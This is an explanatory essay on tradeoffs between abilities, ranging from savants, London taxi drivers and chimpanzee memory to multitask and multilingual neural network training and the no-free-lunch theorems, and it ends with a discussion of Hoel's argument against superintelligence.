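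Savant skills might also trade off against social skills. Happé and Vital have suggested that autistic people who take little interest in other people's minds have more time and mental resources to devote to a narrow interest. If these resources are limited, savants should have weaker social skills than other autistic people. Hughes and colleagues tested this prediction by giving questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who reported a savant skill, 36 autistic adults who didn't and 31 adults who weren't autistic. The two autistic groups had similar scores for social skills and communication, and a further statistical test favored the conclusion that they didn't really differ. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* even reports that autistic people with special abilities tend to have better social skills than other autistic people.

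Hughes and colleagues relied on adults' own reports of their social lives and savant skills. The participants could complete long questionnaires online, so the results may not apply to savants with severe disabilities, who are usually the focus of the tradeoff argument.

### Selection and practice

Part of the apparent tradeoff comes from the definition of a savant as someone with both a mental disability and an outstanding skill. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has such a disability, 1 in 100 has such a skill, and neither makes the other more likely. Among a million people, 100 would have both, and psychiatrists would call them savants. Another 9,900 would have the skill without a disability. Every savant would have a disability, even though the disability did nothing to produce the skill. Treffert notes that child prodigies, who have spectacular skills but no disability, typically have high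 IQs in all areas.

Selection can't be the whole explanation if outstanding skills really are more common in autistic people than in others. But the traits that help people develop these skills may differ from those that cause disability. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, savants scored higher than other autistic people on sensory sensitivity, on technical and spatial interests, and on *systemizing*, the drive to find rules and patterns. They also scored higher on one of four scales of obsessional behavior, the one covering worries and the need to get things "just right". Someone with these traits may practice far more than other people.

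Practice alone can produce extraordinary memory in people without any disability. Hughes and colleagues mention "memory athletes" who have learned thousands of digits of pi using memory techniques and, for the best, thousands of hours of training. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to savants. Some observers describe gifts that appear between the ages of 5 and 8 and don't improve with practice. Treffert, who once thought savants uncreative, reports that over the years many move from copying to improvising and then to composing or drawing new work.

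### Skills that appear or disappear

Cases that follow one person over time are better evidence of a tradeoff than comparisons between people. The best-known case is Nadia, a girl with little language who drew with extraordinary realism. After she received intensive help with language at school, she learned to speak in sentences of two or three words and gradually lost the ability to draw realistically. Some parents and teachers have since worried that educating a savant will destroy the talent.

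Treffert calls this fear the "dreaded trade-off" and says that Nadia is the only exception among the many savants he knows or has worked with. In his experience, training the special skill improves language and daily living skills. This is one clinician's impression, not a controlled study, but Nadia's case alone can't establish that learning to speak caused the loss, because she might have stopped drawing realistically for other reasons.

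Some people also acquire savant skills after an injury or illness. Miller studied 12 people who developed artistic or musical skills when dementia damaged the front and sides of their brains. Treffert writes that most people with acquired skills also lost other abilities, although a few didn't, including one who was struck by lightning. Gaining some abilities while losing others fits the idea that one part of the brain can suppress another, so that damage to the first releases the second.

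However, dementia doesn't show what a healthy brain has to give up to gain a skill. A disease that destroys brain tissue can cause a loss and a gain together, but a healthy brain might gain the same skill through training, as artists and musicians do.

### Detail and meaning

Exceptional memory might weaken other abilities because remembering details may conflict with extracting meaning. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a man who could repeat long lists of words or numbers years after hearing them. Shereshevsky complained that he remembered faces poorly because they change with every expression. Someone who stored each expression as a separate image might find it harder to recognize the person. *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* (Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues, 2018) returns to his case.

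Shereshevsky's complaint about his memory for faces is weak evidence by itself. He was one man, and a person who forgets almost nothing else may notice ordinary lapses more than other people do.

Snyder (2009) argues in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* that everyone's brain contains the raw detail that savants use, but usually keeps it out of awareness once it has attached a concept or label. Labels let people decide faster with partial information. If this is right, savants have access to the detail because their brains fail to suppress it.

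Snyder and other researchers tried to produce the same effect in healthy volunteers with *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, in which a coil near the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. Low-frequency pulses temporarily reduce activity in the area below the coil. The researchers targeted the left anterior temporal lobe, an area near the left temple that helps people understand what words and objects mean. The table shows the results Snyder reports.

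| Task | Volunteers | Result after stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a dog, horse or face from memory | 11 | Drawing style changed markedly in 4 |
| Spotting repeated words in familiar proverbs | The same 11 | Noticeable improvement in 2 |
| Guessing how many items were on a screen | 12 | More accurate guesses by 10 |
| Remembering without false memories | 14 | 36% fewer false memories |

The first two results are weak. A change of style isn't necessarily an improvement, and only two of the four people whose drawings changed also had a session with an inactive coil.

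Number guessing gives better evidence. Volunteers saw 50 to 150 items for 1.5 seconds, too briefly to count them, and guessed the number. They made 20 guesses before stimulation, 20 just after it and 20 an hour later. Eight of the ten who improved got worse again after an hour, and none of those eight showed the same rise and fall with an inactive coil. Snyder calculates that the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 1,000.

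These groups are small, and Snyder called the evidence preliminary and asked independent researchers to replicate it. He cites another study that found better drawing after stimulation, but showing that the effect is reliable would require larger samples.

The loss is even less certain than the gain. Other experiments found that suppressing the same region made people worse at understanding pictures and words, as Snyder's theory predicts. But they didn't test whether the people who got better at guessing numbers were the same people who got worse at understanding words. In the study of false memories, the volunteers' true memories stayed intact. If a brain can shift toward detail for less than an hour and then back, the balance between detail and meaning is more like an adjustable setting than a permanent limit.

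### London taxi drivers

The best evidence that improving one kind of memory can weaken another comes from people without any disability. To get a license, London taxi drivers have to learn "the Knowledge", the layout of about 25,000 streets and the locations of thousands of places, which usually takes three to four years.

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, compared 20 licensed drivers with 20 other men of similar age, schooling and estimated IQ. The tests included two complex line drawings, the Rey figure and the Taylor figure, which people copy and then redraw from memory half an hour later. The table gives average scores.

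| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two London landmarks is closer to a third (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 | Drivers better |
| Recognizing London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.1 | 37.6 | Drivers better |
| Redrawing the Rey figure (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 | Drivers worse |
| Recalling pairs of words straight away (scaled score) | 10.9 | 12.8 | Drivers worse |
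| Attempts needed to learn the positions of 16 objects | 4.0 | 3.0 | Drivers worse |
| Object positions recalled after 30 minutes (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 | Drivers worse |
| Redrawing the Taylor figure (out of 36) | 19.4 | 22.4 | None |

The drivers had more difficulty than the other men forming new associations, such as which object goes where. They did about as well at recognizing individual words and faces, and on working memory, perception and planning. They weren't impaired by ordinary standards, since their scaled score for word pairs was slightly above the general population's average of 10.

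Two small groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the Knowledge. The drivers scored worse on average on 18 of the 22 memory measures, mostly by small margins. They were also three years older on average. Men who already had an unusual memory might also have been more likely to become taxi drivers.

Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, dealt with this problem by testing 79 trainees at the start of their training. Three to four years later, they retested 39 who had qualified and 20 who had failed or given up. They also tested 31 men who never trained. At the start, the three groups didn't differ significantly on any memory test or in their brain scans.

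By the end, differences had emerged on two tests. Both groups of trainees were better than the untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks. Those who had qualified were worse than the untrained men at redrawing the Taylor figure, while those who hadn't weren't significantly worse. The scans showed growth only in the men who had qualified, in the rear part of the *hippocampus*, a brain structure essential for forming new memories.

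The groups started out equal, so training is the most likely cause of both the gain and the loss. Only the men who qualified showed the loss, which may be because they had learned more. They had trained for about 35 hours a week over 39 months, or roughly 5,800 hours, compared with about 2,600 hours for the others. But there were only 20 men in the other group, so a modest loss among them could have gone undetected.

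The evidence about the loss is less consistent than the evidence about the gain. In 2009, Woollett and Maguire suggested that there was no significant gap on the Taylor figure because it is easier to describe in words than the Rey figure. Two years later, the gap on the Taylor figure was significant. The drivers' average on it had also been lower in 2009, so both studies may reflect a moderate disadvantage that is only sometimes detectable in groups of this size.

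The cause of the loss is also unclear. In the 2009 study, the front part of the hippocampus was smaller in the drivers than in the other men, which might have made the drivers worse at forming associations. In the 2011 study, the men who qualified had trouble with the figure but showed no measurable shrinkage in that part of the hippocampus. Woollett and Maguire speculate that the shrinkage comes later. They also suggest that learning so much may push the connections between brain cells close to their storage limit.

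Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, give some support to the idea that old knowledge gets in the way of new. Taxi drivers learned their way around an unfamiliar town better than other people did, so their training improved a general skill. But they did less well when they had to learn a new district and fit it into their extensive knowledge of London.

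The tradeoff may not be permanent. According to Woollett and Maguire's 2011 paper, retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern in both memory and the hippocampus, which may mean the brain returns toward normal when people stop using the Knowledge.

The drivers did better on some tests and the men who never trained did better on others, so neither group dominates. Unlike most savants, the drivers also seem to have lost some abilities because they gained others. But the losses are modest and affect a few kinds of new learning rather than general ability.

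### Ayumu and the cognitive tradeoff hypothesis

The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa proposed a much larger tradeoff, between memory and language. In 2007 he and Sana Inoue reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals. Several numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in numerical order. He did this better than university students when the numerals appeared most briefly.

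According to Matsuzawa's *cognitive tradeoff hypothesis*, the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was good at taking in a whole scene at a glance, and humans lost some of this ability as their brains developed language. Grouping things under words would have been more useful to them than remembering every detail. Snyder's explanation of why most people aren't savants is similar.

The comparison was unfair to the students because Ayumu had practiced with numerals for a long time and they hadn't. In studies by Silberberg and Kearns (2009) and Cook and Wilson (2010), people matched him after extensive practice at the same kind of task. Having language therefore doesn't prevent people from learning the skill.

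Ayumu may still be unusually quick, but not all chimpanzees are. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023) compared four chimpanzees with five people at touching four numerals in order. Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, responded in about 0.7 seconds whether the numerals had one digit or two. People without training took about 1 second when all the numerals had one digit and 1.5 seconds when all had two. The other two chimpanzees, Ai and Pal, showed a pattern similar to the people's.

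Matsuzawa's hypothesis could still be true of evolution. Chimpanzees might need less practice than people to learn such tasks, but testing this would require giving both species the same training from the same age. Even if the species differed, that wouldn't show that language caused the difference, since humans and chimpanzees have diverged in many other ways.

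## Training one network on many tasks

Learning the layout of London seemed to make taxi drivers a little worse at some other kinds of memory, perhaps because the connections between their brain cells were close to a storage limit. Researchers can't enlarge a driver's hippocampus to find out whether the loss would go away, but they can enlarge a neural network and choose which tasks it trains on. They often look for *negative transfer*, in which a network does worse on one task because it also trained on another. If negative transfer persisted however large the network was, Kelly would have good reason to compare a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife.

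### Two tasks and one parameter

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures its errors on a task. The *gradient* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. When two tasks share parameters, each has its own gradient, and the two gradients can point in opposite directions.

The smallest example has one parameter, w. The loss on task 1 is (w − 1)², which is zero when w is 1. The loss on task 2 is (w + 1)², which is zero when w is −1.

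| w | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Training on the sum of the losses ends at w = 0, where the gradients, −2 and 2, cancel out. Each task then has a loss of 1. Every value of w from −1 to 1 is on the Pareto frontier, and developers can choose a point on it by weighting the tasks. For example, if task 1 counts for 75% and task 2 for 25%, training ends at w = 0.5.

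Now suppose the network has a second parameter, v, which it adds to w on task 1 and subtracts from w on task 2. The losses become (w + v − 1)² and (w − v + 1)², and both are zero when w is 0 and v is 1. Ordinary training finds this solution. If both parameters start at zero, the tasks pull w in opposite directions but both push v upward.

The network therefore had to compromise because it had too few parameters. The extra parameter helps only because the network has information about which task it is doing. If the two tasks required different answers to the same input and nothing indicated which task applied, no number of parameters would bring both losses to zero.

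### When tasks help each other

Early research on training one network for several tasks found that the tasks often helped each other. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car from a strip of road image. Some learned only to steer. Another also learned eight related tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, and all nine tasks shared a layer of the network. This multitask network had a steering error 15.9% lower than the best single-task network, although both kinds received the same images.

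Caruana checked that the extra tasks helped because of the information in them. When he shuffled the correct answers to these tasks among the training examples, the advantage disappeared. He also trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, with predicting their laboratory results as extra tasks. Doctors don't have these results when they decide whom to admit to hospital, so the network couldn't use them as inputs, but learning to predict them reduced its errors by 5–10%.

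One of Caruana's results hints at a tradeoff. A robot had to predict what its sensors would detect 1, 2, 4 and 8 meters ahead. Learning all four distances together cut the error by 10.9% at 8 meters and raised it by 2.7% at 1 meter, although the increase was not statistically significant. Caruana suggested that training on several tasks may help hard tasks at the expense of easy ones, which have less room to improve.

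*Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the answer depends on the resource budget. The networks did up to five tasks on images of building interiors, such as labeling objects, estimating depth and finding edges. The study compared each multi-task network with two sets of single-task networks, one in which every network was as large as the multi-task network and one in which the networks together used as much computation as it did. The table gives the average results for the smaller type of network.

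| Tasks in one network | Compared with full-size separate networks | Compared with separate networks on the same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56% worse | 1.15% worse |
| 3 | 7.23% worse | 4.23% better |
| 4 | 10.69% worse | 4.86% better |
| 5 | 19.00% worse | 0.34% better |

Five full-size specialist networks beat the generalist by 19%, but they use five times as much computation. When total computation is the same, the generalist does about as well as the specialists.

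Training two tasks together also worked better on average in a larger network, which did almost three times as much computation per image. The average effect changed from 1.15% worse to 13.54% better, mostly because of very large gains in finding edges and keypoints (distinctive points in an image). Estimating the orientation of surfaces still got about 4% worse on average. Different pairs of tasks worked well in the small and large networks, so negative transfer doesn't seem to be a fixed property of a pair.

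### Editing the gradients or adding the losses

Researchers have tried to reduce negative transfer by changing how training combines the tasks' gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients *conflicting* if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other.

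Suppose two tasks share two parameters and have gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), and a small step against it reduces the loss on task 1 but leaves the loss on task 2 about the same. PCGrad changes the gradients to (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 2), and a small step against it reduces both losses.

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between two tasks' gradients does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other task more than expected. They don't claim that conflict is harmful by itself, since following the average gradient should still reduce the total loss. In their experiments, PCGrad improved results on a set of simulated robot tasks by more than 30 percentage points.

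PCGrad can't remove a tradeoff that comes from too few parameters. In the example with one parameter, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions whenever w is between −1 and 1, so PCGrad cancels both and training stops. If w starts at 0.9, it stays there, with losses of 0.01 and 3.61, whereas training on the sum of the two losses would move w to 0.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply adding the losses. The researchers used three sets of image tasks, one of which had 40 tasks, and a set of simulated robot tasks. They also gave the simple method standard protections against *overfitting*, in which a network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

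No special method consistently beat adding the losses. On the 40 image tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train as adding the losses. On 50 robot tasks, adding the losses took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two other methods took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods had looked better in earlier studies partly because they also reduce overfitting. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), based on large experiments on language and vision tasks.

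These results may not apply to tasks that conflict strongly. Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that adding the losses could do worse in settings they didn't test. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) describes common two-task image benchmarks, including one that Kurin and colleagues used, as only weakly conflicting. Researchers are still developing gradient methods, and *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies them to multilingual language models.

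### Adding languages to one model

Languages make a good test because researchers can keep adding them to a model and measure how well it still handles the first ones. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues did this while developing XLM-R, a model of 100 languages (*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, 2019). They trained small trial models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages, then measured how accurately each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

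Training on 15 languages instead of 7 improved accuracy, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all the languages tested. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues call this the "curse of multilinguality" and attribute it to each language's shrinking share of the model's capacity.

Widening the network raised the 30-language model's accuracy to match the 7-language model's. The 100-language model still lagged after an even larger increase in width, and Conneau and colleagues attribute this to the fixed vocabulary of 150,000 words and word pieces that all its languages had to share. In a separate experiment, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 raised accuracy by 2.8%, even though the researchers narrowed the rest of the network to keep the number of parameters the same. So part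 of the loss came from how the model divided its parameters between the vocabulary and the rest of the network.

The finished XLM-R, with 550 million parameters, averaged 91.8 on a set of English tests, close to the 92.8 of RoBERTa, a strong English-only model. In another comparison, a 7-language model scored 80.0% when it learned the test task from examples in all seven languages, and 76.2% when it saw examples only in English. Models trained on one language each scored 77.5%.

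Size has a similar effect in speech recognition. According to *XLS-R* (2021), a multilingual model with 0.3 billion parameters was significantly worse at recognizing English speech than an English-only model of the same size. A version with 1 billion parameters did better than the English-only model when both had ten minutes of transcribed speech to learn from, but slightly worse when they had ten hours.

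Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, varied the size of a multilingual translation model and compared its loss on one pair of languages with the loss of a model trained only on that pair. If the multilingual model had the higher loss, they called the relative difference *interference*. For example, a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.0 would be 10% interference. If the multilingual model had the lower loss, they called the difference *synergy*.

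In one set of experiments, 15 million of the 75 million sentence pairs were English–Spanish. Models with 11 million and 44 million parameters had severe interference, a model with 176 million had none, and one with 705 million had significant synergy. Interference depended on the size of the model relative to the data. A model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish examples had nearly the same pattern of interference as one with a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of the examples.

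Shaham and colleagues also examined how often training should use each language. Developers control this with a *sampling temperature*, and higher temperatures make the languages' shares of training more equal. Suppose one language has 16 million examples and another has 1 million. The smaller language makes up 6% of training at a temperature of 1, 20% at 2, and 36% at 5, a common choice in earlier work.

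In the small models, a higher temperature usually helped languages with little data and hurt those with a lot. In the larger models, a temperature of 1 or 2 was often better than 5 for both groups. Some of the negative transfer in earlier studies may therefore have come from a poor choice of temperature.

### How much capacity another language needs

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much developers have to enlarge a model to add languages without losing quality in the ones it already has. They ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted this formula for the loss on one language:

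Loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in that language. L, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. Adding languages makes the capacity term worse, because the exponent 0.11 is positive, but slightly reduces the need for text in that language, because the exponent −0.04 is negative.

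Longpre and colleagues calculate that a model covering four times as many languages needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training text in total. The other rows in the table follow from the same formula.

| Increase in languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 17% less | 2.0 times |
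| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 32% less | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 5.3 times | 47% less | 9.3 times |

By this formula, each added language requires fewer extra parameters than the one before. Going from 1 language to 2 takes about 18% more parameters, while going from 100 to 101 takes about 0.2% more.

A developer could instead train ten separate models, each covering a tenth of the languages. If each group needed as much computation and as many parameters as the original languages did, the ten models together would need 10 times as much of both. One large model would need 9.3 times the computation to train but only 1.7 times the parameters. It would use more computation per answer, though, because every answer would pass through a model about 75% larger than the separate ones. The developer could then add languages without losing quality by accepting a moderate increase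 in computation.

The averages hide differences between languages. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages in equal parts to measure how one language affects another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Languages with the same script usually combined better than languages with different ones. Shaham and colleagues had found that similarity between languages mattered mainly when one language had very few examples, and hardly at all with the full data.

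The formula also applies only to the conditions of the experiments, which used models much smaller than today's largest and equal amounts of text in each language. It can be used to calculate how much larger a model has to be, but there may not be enough text in every language to train a model of that size.

### Doing two tasks at once

A network that has learned several tasks may be unable to do them at the same time, just as a person who can both read and hold a conversation may be unable to do both at once. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues argue that sharing representations between tasks speeds up learning but also prevents a network from doing the tasks together.

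Suppose a person sees colored shapes and can respond by speaking or by pressing a button. This allows four tasks: saying the color, saying the shape, pressing a button for the color and pressing a button for the shape.

- A network with *shared representations* has one group of units for color and one for shape. Both groups connect to both responses, because each is useful for speaking and for pressing.
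- A network with *separate representations* has four groups of units, one for each task, and each group connects to only one response.

The shared network learns faster because practice at saying colors also improves the color units that it uses for pressing buttons. But if it has to say the color and press a button for the shape at the same time, the color units and the shape units both send signals to both responses, so the shape interferes with speech and the color interferes with the button press. The separate network avoids this *cross-talk*, but it has to learn to recognize colors twice.

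*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) explains that whether a network develops shared or separate representations depends on how it is trained. A network that practices one task at a time tends to develop shared representations, since nothing penalizes the cross-talk. A network that has to perform tasks at the same time makes errors because of cross-talk, and reducing those errors leads it to separate the tasks' representations. Researchers had already established this for small networks on simple artificial tasks, and the 2020 paper reports that the same is true of deeper networks on more complex tasks.

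Which arrangement is better depends on how often the tasks have to be done together. If each group of units takes 1,000 practice trials to learn, the shared network needs 2,000 trials and the separate one 4,000. If doing two tasks together saves as much time as one practice trial takes, the separate network makes up for its extra training after 2,000 pairs of tasks. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) similarly analyzes how an ideal learner would weigh faster learning against the time saved by working in parallel.

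The theory offers an explanation for why people struggle to do two things at once. On one older view, they struggle because both tasks depend on a single central control system. Under the *multiple-resource hypothesis*, which *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* traces to work by Allport, Antonis and Reynolds in 1972 and later researchers, the tasks compete for more specific resources, including representations they share. If central control is the limit, any two demanding tasks should interfere with each other, but if shared representations are the limit, interference should depend on how much the tasks overlap, and practicing them together should reduce it by separating the representations.

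Even if this explanation is right for people, the limit is weaker for software. A developer can train one network with shared representations, then run two copies on different tasks. This doubles the computation while the tasks are running but requires no extra training. A brain can't copy itself, so it has to choose between learning quickly and working in parallel.

### Training a finished network further

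Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further to make it better at a particular task. If the new training includes no examples of the old tasks, the model can get worse at them, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

The example with one parameter is the extreme case. Training on task 1 alone brings w to 1. Then training on task 2 alone moves w to −1 and raises the loss on task 1 from 0 to 4. Training on both together would have ended at w = 0, with a loss of 1 on each.

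Forgetting can happen even if the network has enough parameters for both tasks. Suppose the network uses a parameter w for both tasks and adds a parameter v only on task 2, with losses (w − 1)² for task 1 and (w + v + 1)² for task 2. Both losses are zero when w is 1 and v is −2. If both parameters start at zero, training on task 1 brings w to 1 and leaves v at 0. Training on task 2 then lowers both parameters equally, until w is 0 and v is −1. The loss on task 2 is now zero, but the loss on task 1 has risen to 1. Training on task 2 stopped at the nearest solution to that task, and nothing in it favored solutions that also worked for task 1.

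Two simple remedies work in this example. If the developer holds w fixed during the second stage, v falls to −2 and both losses are zero. Mixing examples of task 1 into the second stage leads to the same solution. The first remedy requires parameters that the old task doesn't use, and the second requires the old examples and extra computation. Neither requires the network to be worse at one task to be better at the other.

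Further training can change large models in unwanted ways. For example, GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training. But developers choose what further training includes, so a loss like this doesn't show that the ability lost is incompatible with the ability gained.

Starting from a generalist can also limit how good a specialist becomes. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model with 2 billion parameters on one language at a time and compared it with models of the same size trained from scratch on that language. The fine-tuned models were better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't explain why. The fine-tuned models may also have lost some of their ability in other languages, which the study didn't measure. A developer can keep the old abilities by saving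 a copy of the original model, but then a person or a program has to choose which model answers each question.

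## Specialists, generalists and the no-free-lunch theorems

A developer who keeps a separate model for each job expects each one to do its job better than a single general model would. Some critics of superintelligence think mathematics guarantees this, citing the *no-free-lunch theorems*. These imply that if one method beats another on some set of problems, the other must do better on the rest. If the theorems described minds in the real world, every gain would bring a loss, and Kelly's premise would hold for all minds, whatever their resources.

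### Three inputs and eight functions

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. A search method here is a program that looks for the best of many options by testing them one at a time. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples, which is easier to follow in a small case.

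Suppose a yes/no question has three possible inputs, A, B and C. There are eight possible functions, one for each way of assigning yes or no to the inputs. Two learners see the correct answers for A and B and have to guess the answer for C. One always guesses the same answer as B, and the other always guesses the opposite.

| Answers for A, B, C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|
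| yes, yes, yes | Right | Wrong |
| yes, yes, no | Wrong | Right |
| yes, no, yes | Wrong | Right |
| yes, no, no | Right | Wrong |
| no, yes, yes | Right | Wrong |
| no, yes, no | Wrong | Right |
| no, no, yes | Wrong | Right |
| no, no, no | Right | Wrong |

Each learner guesses C correctly for four of the eight functions, as would any other rule. Any pair of answers for A and B fits exactly two functions, one with a yes for C and one with a no, so every guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

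The search version works in much the same way. Suppose A, B and C are boxes, a yes means that a box contains a prize, and the player wants to find a prize by opening as few boxes as possible. Seven of the eight functions include at least one prize. Whatever order the player chooses, they find the first prize in the first box they open for four of these functions, in the second box for two, and in the third box for one. The average over the seven functions is always 11/7, or about 1.57 boxes.

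The learning result covers only inputs that the learner hasn't seen. A learner who remembers the answers for A and B will do better on those inputs than one who forgets them, and the theorem doesn't imply that the first learner will do worse on any others.

The theorem doesn't include a resource budget either. Wolpert and Macready count how many options a program tests and ignore how long it takes to choose them. A learner with a million times as much computation would still get C right half the time, the same as a coin flip. If the theorem described the real world, people would be no better than lizards at guessing anything new.

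### Why the real world is different

The theorem's average gives every function equal weight, including functions without any pattern. Suppose instead that A, B and C are three consecutive days and that the answer changes at most once, which rules out yes-no-yes and no-yes-no. The learner who copies B is now right for four of the remaining six functions, and the other learner for only two. In the search game, a player who starts with the two end boxes now opens 1.4 boxes on average to find a prize, compared with 1.6 for a player who goes from left to right.

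Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for the search theorem. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if shuffling the answers among the inputs always produces a function in the set. The six functions don't meet this condition because shuffling yes-yes-no can produce yes-no-yes, which is not one of them. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it.

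Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the equal weighting was only a mathematical tool, but warns that showing the world isn't uniform is not enough to justify a method. In a world that contained only yes-no-yes and no-yes-no, the learner that guesses the opposite of B would always be right. A defender of general learners therefore has to show that real problems share a pattern and that the learners are suited to it.

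In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to show both. They measure how patterned a dataset is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If coin tosses determined the labels, the chance of finding a program even 20 bits shorter than the plain list of labels would be less than 1 in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets by far more than 20 bits, so those labels almost certainly don't come from the uniform distribution.

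They also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even outside the domains they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays, advertisement clicks and other subjects into images, and networks designed for photographs learned to predict the labels well even though these images had no visual structure. OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences generated by short rules than to those generated by long ones, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even an untrained language model favored simple sequences.

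Specialized methods may still suit different amounts of data. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better than the larger ViT on small datasets and worse on a large one. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, and the combination did well on both small and large datasets. A developer can also automate the choice of method. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if a program picked the best of 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 examples, the chosen model's accuracy on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score.

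These arguments concern learning methods. A company could use the same method to train one network on proteins and another on poems, and each network would be a specialist. Goldblum and colleagues give good reason to reject the idea that every kind of problem needs its own learning method, but a single network trained on both might still do each job worse than a specialist.

### Hoel's No Free Lunch principle

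Hoel, the neuroscientist who uses the theorems to argue against superintelligence, accepts part of this reply. In a 2017 essay, later updated in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he grants that the theorems cover all possibilities without weighting them by how likely they are. He prefers a broader "No Free Lunch principle", which he applies to evolution, learning and engineering. In his view, adapting an organism or a neural network to do one thing makes it worse at something else.

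Hoel's main argument is an analogy to an imaginary "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks such a creature could never exist, even though anyone can define it. He draws the same conclusion about a mind that could play perfect Go, instantly spot two matching pixels on a noisy screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

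Hoel proposes replacing the scale that has a superintelligence at the top with the "tangled bank" from the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, where plants, birds, insects and worms live together and depend on each other. He expects many forms of intelligence, each adapted to its own problems. A generalist that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that gave up some abilities to maximize others. This was a fair description of AI when he wrote the essay, since separate programs flew planes and filtered spam.

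Like Kelly, Hoel compares the generalist with the best specialists, but Bostrom's superintelligence only has to beat people. A polar bear is stronger, faster and more resistant to cold than a person, even though an orca swims better and a tardigrade is hardier. A reader who replied to Hoel's essay pointed out that the no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that humans could be far from the Pareto frontier. Software could also reorganize itself for each task, which a body can't do.

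Hoel later acknowledged that single AI agents had come to do well at several tasks without the kind of module switching he had described. He now expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks "true superintelligence" is impossible. This concession weakens his principle. If one system can match people at everything they do, the disadvantages of generality don't prevent it from reaching the human level, and Hoel needs to explain why they would stop it just above that level.

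### Programming contests

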